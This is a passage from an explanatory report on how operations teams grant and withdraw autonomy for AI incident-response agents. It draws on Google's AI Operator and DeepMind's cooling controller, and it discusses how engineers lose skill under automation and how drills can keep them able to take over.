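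Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. It has run on thousands of incidents, though they don't report how often its changes did harm, with or without approval.

Once a type of change has run well without approval, the team can widen its scope one way at a time, for example by adding a second service, allowing night hours or raising the rate limit. If the team does several of these at once and failures increase, it won't know which one to reverse. Each new type of change needs its own record. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many narrow permissions rather than one general permission to operate everything.

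A team can also use AI without letting it act autonomously. Krafton, the publisher of the video game PUBG, uses AI only to assist its engineers, because a wrong action in an incident could be hard to roll back. Krafton's average repair time still fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Junghun Kim, an engineer there, credits the company's whole incident process rather than AI. If repairs already take only ten minutes, autonomy can save less time.

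### Withdrawing autonomy

Withdrawing autonomy should be much easier than granting it. Under *HAIF*, any team member can move an AI system down a level without formal approval, and a critical error triggers an immediate demotion. Weber and Taneja also make demotion automatic, but they require new evidence and a new decision by a person before restoring the higher level.

Limits on an agent's autonomy can match the size of the problem. In Malik's design, too many failures in one category of incident reduce the agent's authority for that category, while a rise in failures across all categories can put the whole system in advisory mode. At Google, the software that carries out AI Operator's changes sends an individual request to an engineer for approval if it detects unusual risk. Engineers there also have a "red button" that can pause all the agents' actions or revoke their right to act alone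 across the company.

Waiting for failures is a slow way to discover that an agent has become worse. Suppose a new model raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 2%. At five changes a day, the first harmful change would appear after ten days on average, and the second after 20. The team should therefore withdraw autonomy when something important changes, before any harm appears. Zhao and colleagues recommend this whenever the evidence, the tools or the operating conditions change materially. The table gives examples.

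| What changed | Where the type of change should go |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new instructions for the agent | Replay, then a shadow run |
| A new tool or a wider credential | Approval, after repeating the tests of the gate |
| The service, for example if it now keeps customers' baskets in memory | Approval for that service until someone reviews its risk |
| Monitoring data that is missing or in a new format | A shadow run |
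| One serious harmful change | Approval at once, until the team finds the cause and adds the case to its replays |
| More rollbacks, overrides or unfamiliar incidents | Approval while someone investigates |

The team can carry out these rules only if it knows when a change happens. It should record the model's version with every action and ask the vendor for notice of updates.

Conditions can also change while the agent and the service's design stay the same. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how, when AI-written code greatly increases the number of changes, rolling back to the last good version may remove dozens of unrelated edits, including security fixes. A rollback that was safe to automate when the shop released new code once a week may need approval when it releases 20 times a day.

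Withdrawing autonomy also sends work back to people. If an agent has been making 50 changes a day on its own, a sudden return to approval creates 50 requests a day, possibly in the middle of an outage. The team should decide in advance who would review them and which changes could wait. For simple repairs, it can keep the old fixed rules as a backup for the agent.

### Google's data-centre cooling

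Google's cooling system is an early example of a move from advice to direct control. In July 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced that machine learning had made the cooling of Google's data centres much more efficient. At that stage the system recommended settings, and operators checked and applied them.

By 2018, Google had let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the idea came from the operators. They had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

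The new system worked in a cycle of five minutes:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence or that broke the operators' safety limits, and chose the ones that would use the least energy.
4. The data centre's local control system checked these actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

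Operators could take over at any time, and the cooling system would then switch smoothly back to conventional rules. Google also started with a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for greater safety.

The gain in cooling efficiency grew from about 12% when direct control launched to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute this growth to the increasing amount of training data. They compared the system with the data centres' past performance rather than with similar sites still under manual control, so other improvements could account for part of the gain.

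The 40% and 30% figures also don't show that direct control saved less than advice, because they come from different announcements and may cover different sites and conditions. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may not indicate what another operator can expect.

Cooling was easier to automate than general operations in several respects. The system made the same kind of decision 288 times a day, so it passed 3,000 decisions in less than two weeks, though successive decisions were far from independent. The energy used per unit of cooling was a clear measure of success. Temperatures usually change gradually, and the next cycle could correct a poor setting. Operators already knew the safe limits and had a working set of rules to fall back on. By contrast, an operations agent may face new faults, misdiagnose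 their causes, and make changes that can do all their damage in a second.

Jim Gao, a co-author of both announcements, has continued the work outside Google and now runs Phaidra, which sells AI for data centres. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists a March 2026 project on liquid cooling with the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital. In September Phaidra announced a deployment at Aligned Data Centers, which it describes as giving operators insights. Newer products therefore don't necessarily start with direct control.

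The equipment has changed too. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* (2025) describes Project Deschutes, a new liquid cooling system for data centres that run AI. A controller trained on air-cooled buildings would have little relevant training data for such a system. Under the withdrawal rules above, a change that large should return the controller to a shadow run.

### What engineers lose

When a tool makes routine repairs alone, engineers get less practice. Suppose five engineers share 20 incidents a month, or four each. If the tool resolves 16 of them, the engineers share only the four it couldn't resolve, an average of less than one each.

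*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and leaves people with the difficult ones. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may no longer be able to run it well. Yet she has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

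Engineers also lose knowledge of the system. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and learn little of it from classroom instruction alone. She suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that knowledge. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how experienced engineers in software operations use such knowledge to recognise a familiar fault and check the likely cause at once, while a newcomer has to investigate from the beginning.

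The third loss is readiness to take over. An operator in control of a plant keeps track of its present state and what it is likely to do next. Building that picture takes time, and Bainbridge noted that some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An engineer whom the agent pages halfway through an outage doesn't have that time. Watching the agent all day would not solve this, because people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

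Automation can also hide a fault that is getting worse. If an agent restarts a service whenever its memory fills up, customers may notice nothing while the restarts go from weekly to hourly. The team should get an alert when the same repair becomes more frequent, even if every repair succeeds.

Evidence from today's operations teams is mostly experience and opinion. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times after it mistook a broken cache for a shortage of servers. He recognized the mistake because he had seen that outage many times, and he thinks a new colleague would believe Claude. But he also describes a colleague, two or three months into the job, who used Claude to find the cause of another fault before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. AI can clearly help a newcomer solve an incident, but these accounts don't show whether the newcomer learns enough to notice when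 it is wrong.

*The Ironies of A^2 I^2* applies Bainbridge's argument to software incidents and includes stories that Reed gathered from other engineers. In one, a team responding to an incident asked an AI tool to translate a feature from one programming language to another, and the resulting code caused a second incident. According to the talk's published summary, over-reliance on AI can double recovery times. Such stories show that these problems can happen, but not how often.

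Studies in other fields have found a loss of skill among people who use AI. SigNoz, a monitoring company, cites a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during bowel examinations. After a period of using AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28% to 22%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews further studies that found weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities, and warns that beginners may never acquire the skills that experts lose. The size of the effect on engineers who respond to incidents is still unknown.

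Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that average repair times will fall while the hardest incidents take much longer. Kalache works for Rootly, which sells incident-management software, and offers no data for the prediction, but a team could easily miss such an effect in its usual statistics. In this invented example, the average repair time falls even though difficult incidents take two-thirds longer.

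| | Before autonomy | After autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 routine incidents | 30 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
| 10 difficult incidents | 180 minutes each | 300 minutes each |
| Average | 45 minutes | 34.5 minutes |

A team should therefore report repair times separately for incidents that people handle. It should compare incidents of similar difficulty, because people will be left with harder incidents as the agent takes over the easy ones.

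### Keeping people able to take over

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue against trying to preserve manual skills, which they consider impossible to scale. They want engineers to design safety limits, prepare test data and govern the agents instead. This makes sense for skills that nobody will need again, but Google still depends on engineers who can diagnose unfamiliar faults, because AI Operator hands an incident to a person when it can't find the cause or would have to act outside its limits. The agent posts its full investigation history, which helps engineers catch up faster but gives them no practice in diagnosis.

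Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. An operations team can reserve one in ten routine incidents for an engineer to diagnose and repair herself, as long as the delay would do little harm. Approval-gated mode is a poor substitute for this practice, because the agent still finds the fault and runs the commands, while the engineer only reads the request.

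Her second remedy was practice on simulators. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a system, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of investigating as well as responses to particular failures. Airlines already train this way for rare emergencies. Kalache notes that US captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months.

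Rootly and Uptime Labs have built an incident simulator in which an engineer leads the response to an online shop's outage, while language models play colleagues such as the chief executive. Rootly has an interest in promoting it, but a team can also run a cheap drill by breaking a test copy of its own system. The drill should cover situations that an autonomous agent creates:

- The agent stops halfway through a repair, and the engineer has to work out what it has already changed.
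- The agent gives a confident but wrong diagnosis, such as a capacity shortage when the cache is broken.
- The agent is unavailable. Palcuie's team faces this for real, since it has to repair Claude without Claude's help when Claude goes down.

For each drill, the team should record how long the engineer took to find the cause, whether she found every change the agent had made, and whether she could complete the repair by hand. Comparing these results every few months would give the team its own evidence of whether skills are fading.

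Drills need time that many teams don't set aside. According to APMdigest, the 2026 SRE Report, an annual survey of reliability work, found that only 6% of respondents had protected time for learning and most spent three or four hours a month on it. If five engineers each spend two hours a month on drills, the team should subtract those ten hours from the time that autonomy saves. If a drill shows that nobody on call can make a repair by hand, the team can put that type of change in advisory mode for a few weeks, so that engineers carry it out themselves again.
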